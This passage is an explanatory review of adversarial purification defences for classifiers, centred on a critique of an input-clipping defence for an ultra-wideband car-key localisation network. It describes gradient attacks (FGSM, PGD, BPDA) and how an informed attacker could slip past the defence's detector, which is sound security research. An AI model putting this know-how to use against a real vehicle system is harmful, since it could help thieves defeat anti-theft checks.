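# One-pass input purification against adversarial examples: clipping, filtering and their limits against attackers who know the defence

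## Adversarial perturbations, purification and what the attacker knows

Adversarial purification defends a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, by transforming each input before it reaches the classifier. The transformation, called the purifier, is meant to remove any changes an attacker has made. These changes can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of the image-recognition network GoogLeNet by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

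One-pass purification transforms an input once before the classifier sees it. The transformation may round off pixel values, blur or compress the image, or run it once through a denoising network. This takes little compute and can be added to an existing classifier. Researchers have tried it mostly on images, but also on the radio signals that locate a car key. Whether it stops an attacker who knows about it depends on what the perturbation is made of and on what the classifier relies on.

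### Budgets and norms

The original input x is a list of n numbers, and y is its correct class. The attacker adds a change δ, the adversarial perturbation, and succeeds if the classifier puts x + δ in any class other than y. In a targeted attack, the classifier must put it in one particular wrong class. Without a limit on δ the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore fix a budget ε and require the size of δ to stay within it. They assume that such a small change does not alter the true class, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

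"Size" can mean several things. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the three usual measures:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ: square the changes, add them up and take the root.
- The ℓ0 norm is the count of numbers that changed at all.

For an input of four numbers, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has ℓ∞ norm 0.1, ℓ2 norm 0.2 and ℓ0 norm 4. The perturbation (0.2, 0, 0, 0) has the same ℓ2 norm, but its ℓ∞ norm is 0.2 and its ℓ0 norm is 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can make small changes across the whole input, while one with an ℓ0 budget can make large changes in a few places. Purifiers differ a good deal in which of these kinds of change they can remove.

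Most image benchmarks use the ℓ∞ norm, often with ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues concede that such bounds are a "highly limited" model of real threats. A malware author, for instance, can alter a program as much as they like as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues defend the bounds as a minimum test, arguing that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

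A defended classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Researchers usually cannot compute robust accuracy exactly, because they would have to find the worst perturbation for every input. Instead, they run an attack and measure the share of inputs the classifier still gets right. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that an attack that misses the worst case yields only an upper bound. If accuracy is 60% under some attack, robust accuracy is at most 60% and may be far lower.

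### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose that a classifier chooses between two classes with a linear score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and picks the first class when the score is positive. A perturbation changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may move every input by up to ε in either direction. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight, always by the full ε. Every term then pulls the same way, and the score falls by

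ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights have average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues note, the total is εmn. It grows with the number of inputs, while the largest single change stays at ε.

Consider an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. The clean image scores 1.5. With ε = 0.02, about five steps out of 255, the attacker can shift the score by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. The score drops to −0.5 and the class flips. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing: if each pixel moves by 0.02 up or down at the toss of a coin, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. Concentrated changes do poorly here as well. Even by driving pixels across their entire range, the attacker would have to alter at least 150 of them to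 move the score by 1.5. (A classifier with a few very heavy weights would be a different case, since the attacker could go straight for those.)

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a logistic regression, a linear model, that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on pixels between 0 and 1. They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. This argument has held up less well, as *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured deep networks and found that they bend more sharply along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum is still a good guide to why many small, coordinated changes matter, but it does not account for everything a deep network does.

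### FGSM, BIM and PGD

For a deep network the attacker has no fixed list of weights to read off, but the gradient can stand in for one. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient ∇L lists, for every input value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves each value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

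x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

It costs one backward pass through the network. For logistic regression it finds the worst perturbation exactly.

A single long step can miss when the loss is curved. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore introduced the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which takes many short steps and, after each one, clips every pixel to the range allowed by the budget and the image format. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, FGSM halved a network's accuracy even at the smallest budget tested. BIM made finer changes and fooled the network more often at budgets below 48 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

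Projected gradient descent (PGD) has the same form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD 100,000 times on each of five images, starting from random points near the original. The runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This assumes that the gradients are informative, but a purifier can make them uninformative without removing any adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking.

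### Features that help and can be reversed

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked what the attacker changes when the class flips. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. The attacker then chooses, for each input, the allowed δ that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. The feature is robust if the average stays positive under this attack, and perturbation-sensitive (their term is "useful, non-robust") if it drops below zero. The linear score above would be perturbation-sensitive if its typical margin were 1.5, because y·f(x) would average 1.5 without the attack and −0.5 with it.

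To test whether ordinary classifiers depend on such features, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled training images. They took an image of, say, a dog, picked another class, such as cat, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships marked as frogs. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this set from scratch and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

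| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour images in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is stronger evidence than the result with randomly chosen new classes, where a little information about the true class could leak through the robust features. In the last row, the old class determined the new one, so every visible feature pointed to a wrong answer. A network that had learned only from those features would have failed the test, so the networks must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

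A purifier that erases perturbation-sensitive features therefore removes evidence the classifier uses, which can lower accuracy on clean inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how real these features are, and proposes to judge them by whether a model can learn good general representations from them alone. That may well matter for a theory of vision, but the accuracy lost to purification depends only on what the classifier uses.

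The account is also incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a quirk of one trained network and carry no predictive feature. To detect them, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starts and checked whether the perturbation also changed the copies' answers. Bugs were common at small perturbation budgets, while at larger ones the attack mostly manipulated features. In one test, they applied the mild flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training to adversarial images. When the perturbations had been built not to fool the copies, 85.7% of the images returned to their original class. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's class 95.1% of the time. A light transformation can therefore undo bugs, at least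 when the attacker has not planned for it, but perturbations that act on real features survive it.

### Purifying once, purifying in a loop and retraining

The defended system passes an input x through a purifier P and then a classifier C, so its output is C(P(x)). *DBLP* (2025), a paper on fast image purification, defines purification by its goal: P should turn an adversarial input into something close to the clean original, which C then classifies correctly. P also receives clean inputs and isn't told which they are, so it must keep those classifiable too.

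Purification need not remove the whole perturbation. In the example with 10,000 pixels, halving each change and leaving the rest of the image alone would cut the shift from 2 to 1, and the score would be 0.5, which still gives the correct class. Removing only a fifth of each change would leave a shift of 1.6 and the wrong class. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) designs its purifier to address the perturbation that purification leaves behind. The network hides part of the information in each patch of the image and fills it in from the other patches, processing all patches in parallel.

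That purifier is one-pass, meaning that it computes its output in a small, fixed number of forward passes and takes no gradient steps when an input arrives. Blurring, rounding and JPEG compression are also one-pass. Other purifiers work in a loop. *PixelDefend* (2017) nudges an image towards regions to which a generative model assigns high probability, and it handled 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on a graphics card of the time. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, use a blurred copy of the input only as a guide. Their algorithm repeatedly compares the classifier's representations of the image and the blurred copy, and takes a gradient step that brings the two closer together. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, add random noise to the input and then remove it over many small steps with a generative model. They note that too little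 noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the image's content as well as the perturbation. One-pass purifiers face the same trade-off.

Defences that iterate at test time are slow and hard to evaluate. Croce and colleagues re-examined nine of them and found that they took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the classifier alone. The slowest had a published robust accuracy of 51.02% on CIFAR-10, which the researchers' attack reduced to 3.7%. Four of the nine weakened the underlying classifier.

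Adversarial training takes another route and changes the classifier itself. During training, an attack such as PGD perturbs each example, and the network learns from the perturbed version. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the network's weights and the maximum runs over all δ within the budget. The worst case matters here. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random noise in every pixel, FGSM examples still fooled it at least 86% of the time. Training on FGSM examples brought that down to 17.9%.

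Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ budget 8/255 reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture, but the CIFAR-10 models at this budget still lose 7.59 points on average against ordinary networks of the same or similar design. A purifier avoids the retraining and in principle is not tied to one type of attack. Nie and colleagues observed that purification had usually been less robust than adversarial training when the attacker knew of the defence, although they reported better results for their own method. A direct comparison is often missing because RobustBench, the leaderboard from which Bunzel took the models, excludes defences that are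 random, have zero gradients or optimise at test time, and many purifiers have at least one of these properties.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker unaware of the purifier computes the perturbation against C alone, and the defender then measures C(P(x + δ)). Many of the positive results for purification come from this setting. Carlini and colleagues call success here "an absolute bare-minimum" that provides no evidence about stronger attacks.

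An attacker limited to queries can send inputs to the whole system C(P(·)) and see the chosen class, sometimes with probabilities. The attacker can search for adversarial examples by trial and error, or train a substitute network, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others.

An attacker with full knowledge has the classifier, the purifier and the parameters of both, and can attack C(P(·)) directly. An attack tailored to a defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. The attacker can substitute a smooth approximation if the purifier blocks gradients (BPDA), or average over many draws if the purifier is random (EOT).

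Carlini and Wagner tested how much an attacker's knowledge can matter against a defence that detects adversarial examples rather than purifying them. The defence adds an "adversarial" class to a classifier of handwritten digits. It detected 98.5% of adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked with full knowledge of the defence, they evaded it every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

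Security engineers routinely assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) would grant the attacker at least the model architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. Carlini and colleagues say a defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. Random numbers newly drawn for each input qualify, but a fixed random offset added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

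A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who can only send queries. But the failure of one gradient attack, such as PGD, does not show that a defence withstands a fully informed attacker, because the purifier may only have masked the gradients. An attacker who does not use gradients may then succeed.

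## The clipping defence for car keys and its reported results

Many cars unlock when the owner's key or phone comes near. Thieves have beaten such systems with relay attacks, in which two radios pass signals between a key indoors and a car on the street, so the car responds as if the key were beside it. According to *UWBAD* (2024), a study of jamming attacks, BMW, Tesla and NIO have added ultra-wideband radio to many high-end models to counter relay attacks. The key still proves its identity over a narrowband link, but the car also uses ultra-wideband to check how far away the key is.

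Ultra-wideband radio uses very short pulses. A pulse reaches a receiver first along the direct path and then as echoes off the car body, the ground and nearby walls. The record of these arrivals over time is the channel impulse response. It changes with the position of the key, so a neural network can learn to locate the key from several such records. An attacker who could make the network err might get the car to locate a key in the driver's seat when it is outside.

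Kolli, Mirza and colleagues (2023) proposed a purifier for such a network in *Test-time Adversarial Detection and Robustness for Localizing Humans Using Ultra Wide Band*, presented at the signal-processing conference EUSIPCO. Their method, "non-iterative input clipping", tests whether an input looks adversarial and rescales it if it does. They wanted a one-pass method because a car has little spare computing power and ultra-wideband pulses can arrive between 1 and 50 million times a second. Their experiments perturbed the recorded numbers directly, which leaves open whether a thief could shape a real radio channel in the same way.

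### Two responses to one input

Each input consists of six impulse responses, one from each sensor, with 1,024 values each. Four sensors are around the car and two are inside it. The network classifies the key's location as back, back seat, driver seat, front, left or right.

The network is very small. It cuts the records into four pieces of 256 values per sensor and sends each piece through its own block. Each block applies batch normalisation, then subtracts the mean and the spread of the result. The network joins the four outputs, applies a single 3 × 3 convolution filter, and turns the result into six class probabilities with a softmax, a function whose outputs are positive and add up to 1.

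Batch normalisation rescales values so that their mean is close to 0 and their standard deviation close to 1. During training, the layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of inputs and also keeps a running average of both. After training it normally uses the stored averages. Leaving out a learned scale and offset, it computes

r = (x − m)/s,

where m is the stored mean and s the stored standard deviation.

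Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and found that the statistics inside the network moved away from the stored values used for normalisation. When they normalised each attacked batch with its own statistics instead, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. A mismatch between the two sets of statistics can therefore indicate an attack, at least when the attacker has not tried to avoid it.

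Kolli and colleagues use a mismatch of this sort. They compute the joined output of the four blocks twice, once with the normal batch-normalisation settings and once with a parameter called momentum set to 0, and subtract:

γ = f(x, normal settings) − f(x, momentum 0).

Here f is the joined output, so γ has one entry for every input value, 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 in all.

"Momentum 0" is ambiguous. Momentum controls how quickly the running averages change, and two widely used software libraries define it in opposite ways. In Keras' *BatchNormalization layer*, the new average is momentum × old average + (1 − momentum) × current batch, so a momentum of 0 replaces the old average with the latest batch's value. PyTorch's *BatchNorm1d* swaps the two weights, so a momentum of 0 leaves the old average unchanged. Three of the four researchers behind the car-key defence had used the PyTorch convention in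 *The Norm Must Go On* (Mirza, Micorek and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on adapting networks to fog and other changes in their inputs.

The second run probably normalises the input with the input's own mean and spread, though Kolli and colleagues do not spell this out. This reading fits the Keras definition, and they saved their model in a format from TensorFlow, the software that Keras belongs to. The PyTorch definition would make little sense here, because the stored averages would stay as they were, both runs would give the same output and γ would always be zero. One difficulty is that Keras updates the averages only in training mode, so the second run would have to use that mode.

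### The detector

Let α be the Euclidean length of γ. Kolli and colleagues expect α to be near 0 for clean inputs, because the network learned its statistics from clean data, and larger for adversarial ones. They use α as the temperature of a second softmax, a number that controls how sharply it separates the classes. If y₁, …, y₆ are the network's six class probabilities, the second softmax gives

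ŷᵢ = exp(yᵢ/α) / [exp(y₁/α) + … + exp(y₆/α)].

A small α exaggerates the differences between the classes and a large α flattens them. The largest of the six results is the confidence score, β. Suppose the network is certain, with a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the other five. Then

β = 1/(1 + 5e^(−1/α)),

which is above 0.999 at α = 0.1, about 0.35 at α = 1 and about 0.18 at α = 10, close to the one in six of a pure guess. The winning class never changes, since dividing all six numbers by the same positive α keeps their order. The second softmax therefore helps to detect attacks but cannot correct a wrong answer.

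The detector passes an input as clean if α < 0.2 and β > 0.98, and flags it otherwise. Kolli and colleagues chose both thresholds by looking at plots of clean training samples.

The threshold on α is redundant. With six classes, β can exceed 0.98 only if α is below 0.182, even when the network is certain. At α = 0.2, β is at most 0.967. The decision therefore depends only on β, which varies with both the network's confidence and γ. If the top class has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.08 each, α must be below about 0.095 for the input to pass.

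These are strict limits for a vector with 6,144 entries, since an α of 0.182 means that a typical entry of γ is about 0.002. If the second run uses the input's own statistics, the mean and spread of a clean recording would have to match the stored ones to within a fraction of a percent. That is surprisingly close for a single recording, which is another reason to treat the interpretation with some caution.

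### A gate rather than a clip

If the detector flags an input, the defence multiplies every value by a factor that depends on the matching entry of γ:

x̂ = x · (sigmoid(γ) − sign(γ)).

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The sign function is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 at zero.

| γ | Multiplier | What becomes of a value of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.007 | 2,013 |
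| −1 | 1.269 | 2,538 |
| −0.1 | 1.475 | 2,950 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | −0.475 | −950 |
| 1 | −0.269 | −538 |
| 5 | −0.007 | −13 |

Clipping usually means limiting values to a fixed range, which some other defences do with guarantees. This formula works more like a gate. It passes a value almost unchanged where γ is large and negative, and almost removes it where γ is large and positive. Where γ is near zero, the gate reverses the sign of some values and roughly halves them, and it enlarges others by almost half. It can change a value of 2,000 by 2,950, even when the attacker has added at most 10 to that value.

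The gate also treats positive and negative entries of γ quite differently, and it is hard to see why the sign of γ should show which values the attacker has changed. Suppose that the second run uses the input's own statistics, and consider a group of values that a layer normalises together. Leaving out the learned scale and offset and the later subtraction,

γᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/s − (xᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the group's own mean and standard deviation. If an attack increases the spread and leaves the mean alone, this becomes

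γᵢ = (xᵢ − m)(1/s − 1/σ).

The second bracket is positive, so γ is positive for every value above the mean and negative for every value below it. With a large enough γ, the gate would remove the high values and keep the low ones, whether or not the attacker had changed them.

The same formula shows which perturbations have little effect on γ. If the group's mean and spread match the stored ones, γ is zero everywhere, however the attacker has changed the individual values. Suppose the stored mean is 0, the stored standard deviation is 100, and the attacker adds 10 to half of the values and subtracts 10 from the other half, in a pattern unrelated to the signal. The mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises to only about 100.5. At a peak of 200, the two responses are 2.00 and 1.99, so γ is 0.01 although every value has changed by 10. Changing one of 256 values by 10 moves their mean by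 just 0.04. The subtraction layers may also cancel much of a shift that raises every value by the same amount.

An attacker who knows this can look for a perturbation that keeps the mean and spread of each group steady. That fixes two numbers per group, which leaves the attacker much freedom in choosing the perturbation. Ordinary FGSM does not impose this constraint.

### Data and results

The dataset has 461 samples. Kolli and colleagues shuffled them, trained the network on 231 and attacked the other 230. They used FGSM, BIM and PGD at 15 evenly spaced budgets from ε = 0 to ε = 10, about 0.71 apart.

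The researchers trained on raw signals, with values between about −3,000 and 3,000, because normalised inputs had proved very vulnerable to attack. They describe their perturbation budgets as very high compared with the 8/255 to 64/255 common for images, but the scales differ. An ε of 10 is about 0.17% of the full range of the radio signal, whereas 8/255 is about 3% of the range of a pixel. However, most of an impulse response may lie far below its peaks, so a change of 10 could still be large where the signal is weak.

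For all three attacks, the detector's reported accuracy is 98% on unaltered inputs (ε = 0) and 99% at every other level of ε. The figures for the model without the defence are harder to interpret. At ε = 0 they are 65% for FGSM and 78% for BIM and PGD, but they should be the same because none of the attacks changes the input at that level.

The classification results, in percent, are as follows for seven of the 15 budgets.

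| Model and attack | ε = 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5 | 7.1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, FGSM | 93 | 80 | 67 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Undefended, BIM or PGD | 93 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Adversarially trained, FGSM | 57 | 38 | 23 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| Adversarially trained, BIM | 59 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Adversarially trained, PGD | 72 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
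| Gate and detector, FGSM | 92 | 83 | 77 | 56 | 70 | 88 | 90 |
| Gate and detector, BIM | 92 | 84 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Gate and detector, PGD | 92 | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

The test set has 230 samples, so one percentage point is about two samples. The defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs from 93% to 92%, a difference too small to mean much. Under BIM and PGD at larger budgets, it raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, or about 16 samples. Kolli and colleagues report a single random split, so another split might give somewhat different results.

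They also tested the gate on every input, without the detector. Clean accuracy was 89%, and results on attacked inputs were within a point of those with the detector. The clean accuracy is puzzling because clean inputs have a γ close to 0, where the printed formula multiplies values by about −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. If γ is exactly zero for most values, the gate mainly halves the signal, which might well have little effect on a small, nearly linear network. If γ is slightly positive for some values and slightly negative for others, many values change sign, and it would be remarkable for accuracy to fall by only four points. The code may also use a different formula from the printed one.

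### Why accuracy dips and recovers

Under FGSM, the defended model's accuracy falls to 56% at ε ≈ 2.9, then climbs back to 90% as ε increases. The gate alone produces the same curve, so the detector cannot be responsible. Kolli and colleagues attribute the recovery to the sigmoid in the gate, which could work through its effect on the multipliers. A medium-sized attack gives small values of γ, so the gate flips and stretches parts of the signal while much of the perturbation survives. A larger attack increases γ and brings the multipliers closer to 0 or 1. The gate then keeps some values nearly intact and removes others along with their perturbation, which the classifier may handle better.

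This can be only part of the explanation. In the plots of α, the length of γ stays below about 50, so its squared length stays below about 2,500. An entry of 5 contributes 25 to that total, so at most about 100 of the 6,144 entries can reach 5 in size. A typical entry would be no more than about 0.64, where the multiplier is −0.35 or 1.35. Most of the signal therefore never reaches the range in which the gate is nearly 0 or 1. The explanation could still hold if the few large entries fall on the strongest peaks, which is where γ would be largest if it grows with a value's distance from the mean.

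### A one-step attack that beats PGD

FGSM leaves the undefended network with 6% accuracy, while BIM and PGD leave it with 75%. This order is unexpected, because BIM and PGD take many steps within the same limit on the perturbation and should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM's single step. Awais and colleagues found the expected order in their tests on handwritten digits, where FGSM left an ordinary network with 59.6% accuracy and BIM and PGD both left it with 7.7%.

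Carlini and colleagues recommend this comparison as a basic check on any evaluation, because an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step one is often faulty. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this result as a sign of gradient masking, along with attacks that don't improve as the budget grows. Both signs appear here, with accuracy under BIM and PGD staying at 75% from ε = 1.4 to ε = 10. But they also appear in the undefended network, which has no gate to mask the gradients, so the attack settings are a more likely cause than the defence.

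The BIM and PGD perturbations appear to have stopped growing at a distance of about 1 from the original input, however large the budget. On the undefended model, all three attacks leave 80% accuracy at ε = 0.7. At ε = 1.4, FGSM leaves 67% and the other two leave 75%. Linear interpolation between the two FGSM results gives 75% at ε ≈ 1. The defended model fits the same pattern, with about 81% under FGSM at ε ≈ 1, again by interpolation, and 82% under BIM and PGD. Kolli and colleagues also observe that α hardly changes with the budget for BIM and PGD, as expected if the perturbations had stopped growing. Ten steps of size 0.1 would have this effect, but they report neither the step size nor the number of steps, so this explanation remains an inference.

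Other faults are possible. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify the fixed step size as one weakness of standard PGD and the usual loss function, cross-entropy, as another. Let zᵢ be the network's raw score for class i, pᵢ the probability it assigns to that class and y the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

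∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over the other classes.

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0. Every term in the gradient is then tiny, and the computer may round them all to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was rounded to zero in almost every coordinate. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the model's raw scores by a constant, which does not change any classification.

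Steps that were too short or too few explain BIM's results better than a vanishing gradient does. Input values in the thousands could easily produce raw scores large enough to make the gradient vanish, but that would have stopped FGSM as well, since it takes its only step from the original input, where BIM also starts. FGSM succeeded on most inputs, so the gradient there must usually have been usable.

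A similar argument arose over another defence, Sabre, which *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined. Sabre's developers replied that iterative attacks would do better than one-step attacks if they perturbed only inputs the model had classified correctly. An attack can accidentally push a misclassified input back into its correct class. In the car-key experiment, this could explain very little of the 69-point gap between FGSM and PGD, because the undefended model misclassified only 7% of the clean inputs.

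A few quick tests could have shown whether the attacks were run with bad settings. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step to check for steady progress, trying a smaller step if there is none, and doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. They also note that BIM and PGD are nearly the same except for PGD's random starting point. The agreement between the two in the car-key results is weak confirmation because the same bad settings would make both fail.

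### A larger budget contains every smaller one

The 90% accuracy at ε = 10 cannot be the robust accuracy at that budget. Let A(ε) be the defended system's robust accuracy at budget ε. A perturbation of size 2.9 is also a perturbation of size at most 10, so an attacker with the larger budget can use every perturbation available under the smaller one. Therefore

A(10) ≤ A(2.9) ≤ 56%.

The attacker only needs to run FGSM with ε = 2.9 and ignore the rest of the budget to get this result. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the gate, since someone who can query the system could find the best ε by trying several. The rise from 56% to 90% shows that FGSM becomes a worse attack on this system when its single step is longer, and is not evidence in favour of the defence at large budgets.

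The same bound replaces the 82% reported for BIM and PGD at ε = 10, because an attacker can choose the strongest of the three attacks, which leaves at most 56%.

The true figure may be lower, because different inputs may fail at different budgets. At ε = 2.9, 44% of the inputs fail, and at the next budget, ε ≈ 3.6, 43% fail. If half of those 43% had survived at 2.9, an attacker who tried both budgets on every input would reduce accuracy to about 35%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting, which scores an input as robust only if it survives every attack. The published averages for each budget are not enough to calculate accuracy this way.

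The defended model's mean accuracy under FGSM over the 15 levels is 78%. This average is also a poor summary of robustness, because it includes the results at large budgets, which cannot be estimates of robust accuracy given the result at 2.9.

### The comparison behind the 60.9-point gain

In the abstract of the published version, Kolli and colleagues report that their method raises mean accuracy by 53.3 points for FGSM and 60.9 points for BIM and PGD, compared with an adversarially trained model. The preprint, which Kolli, Mirza and colleagues (2022) posted under the same title, gives gains of 55.33 points for FGSM but only 6.3 points for BIM and PGD, compared with the undefended model. The defended model's results are the same in both versions, so the gains differ because of the change in baseline.

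The adversarially trained models had a clean accuracy of only 57% to 72%. Under BIM and PGD they scored 18% at most budgets, barely better than guessing among six classes, while the undefended model scored 75% under the same attacks. Averaged over all levels under BIM, the undefended model reached 76.5%, the defended model 82.8% and the adversarially trained model 21.9%. Most of the 60.9-point gap between the defended and adversarially trained models is therefore due to the weakness of the adversarially trained baseline.

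Adversarial training normally makes a network more robust to the attack used in training. Kolli and colleagues trained with ε set to 0, 5 and 10, starting from only 231 samples. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to label leaking, in which a network learns to infer the correct class from the perturbations. They note that adversarial training improved accuracy at other perturbation levels by 10 to 15 points. This holds for FGSM at larger budgets, where accuracy rose from about 6% to about 21%, but not for BIM and PGD. A fairer test would need an adversarially trained model that at least matched the undefended one.

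### The case for the method and the missing attack

The method has practical advantages. The model with its defence takes up 162.1 KB and needs no auxiliary network or extra training. It computes the blocks' output under two settings and classifies the rescaled input, so the number of passes is small and fixed. Kolli and colleagues give no timings, but the method clearly needs far less computation than most of the iterative defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested.

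The designer also does not have to choose a perturbation budget in advance, as adversarial training requires. The defence reduces accuracy on clean inputs only slightly, and the defended model did better than the undefended one at every non-zero budget under all three attacks. Under FGSM at ε = 2.9, accuracy rose from 9% to 56%, a large improvement, though against a simple attack. The detector could also be useful without the gate. A car could refuse to unlock when the detector flags an input, and then take another measurement. Refusing 2% of honest attempts may be acceptable if the owner barely notices the delay.

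Mistaking a key on the left side of the car for one at the front may be harmless, but judging that a key is in the driver's seat when it is outside could let a thief drive away. The published accuracies combine all six locations, so readers cannot tell from them how often the attacks caused the dangerous kind of error.

The largest gap is that Kolli and colleagues report no adaptive attack. One of the two obvious attacks for someone who knows the defence is to get past the detector by keeping γ small while making the network confident of a wrong class. The gate then never acts, and the attacker faces only the undefended network, which FGSM reduced to 6%. This is harder than ordinary FGSM because α has to stay below 0.182, but how much harder is unknown without an experiment. The detection rate of 98% to 99% doesn't show how well the detector would resist such an attack, because Carlini and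 Wagner had already evaded a detector with a similar rate on handwritten digits every time.

The other way is to accept the gate and attack its output. The sign function has no useful gradient because it is flat except for a jump at zero, but an attacker can get around this with BPDA. The rest of the network is small and easy to differentiate.

A later defence based on batch normalisation gives an idea of what such a test can find. Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, take the normalisation statistics from a second, frozen network that they trained on other images. This too works in one pass. They ran PGD against the complete system, including the second network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

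| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.3% | 51.6% |
| Statistics from a second network | 87.5% | 31.5% |

The defence kept more clean accuracy than adversarial training and, by Lo and Patel's estimate, took a quarter of the resources to train, but it was clearly less robust. They used only five PGD steps, so a longer attack might lower the 31.5% further.

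## How an attacker adapts to a purifier

A fixed purifier P followed by a classifier C is itself a classifier, G(x) = C(P(x)). An attacker who knows P can search for adversarial examples against G just as against any other network. The purifier makes the system more robust only if fewer inputs have an adversarial example against G than against C within the attacker's perturbation budget.

### What a purifier has to change

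The attacker may submit any x + δ with δ inside the budget, and C then classifies the purified result. All the possible results form the reachable set,

R(x) = {P(x + δ) : δ within the budget}.

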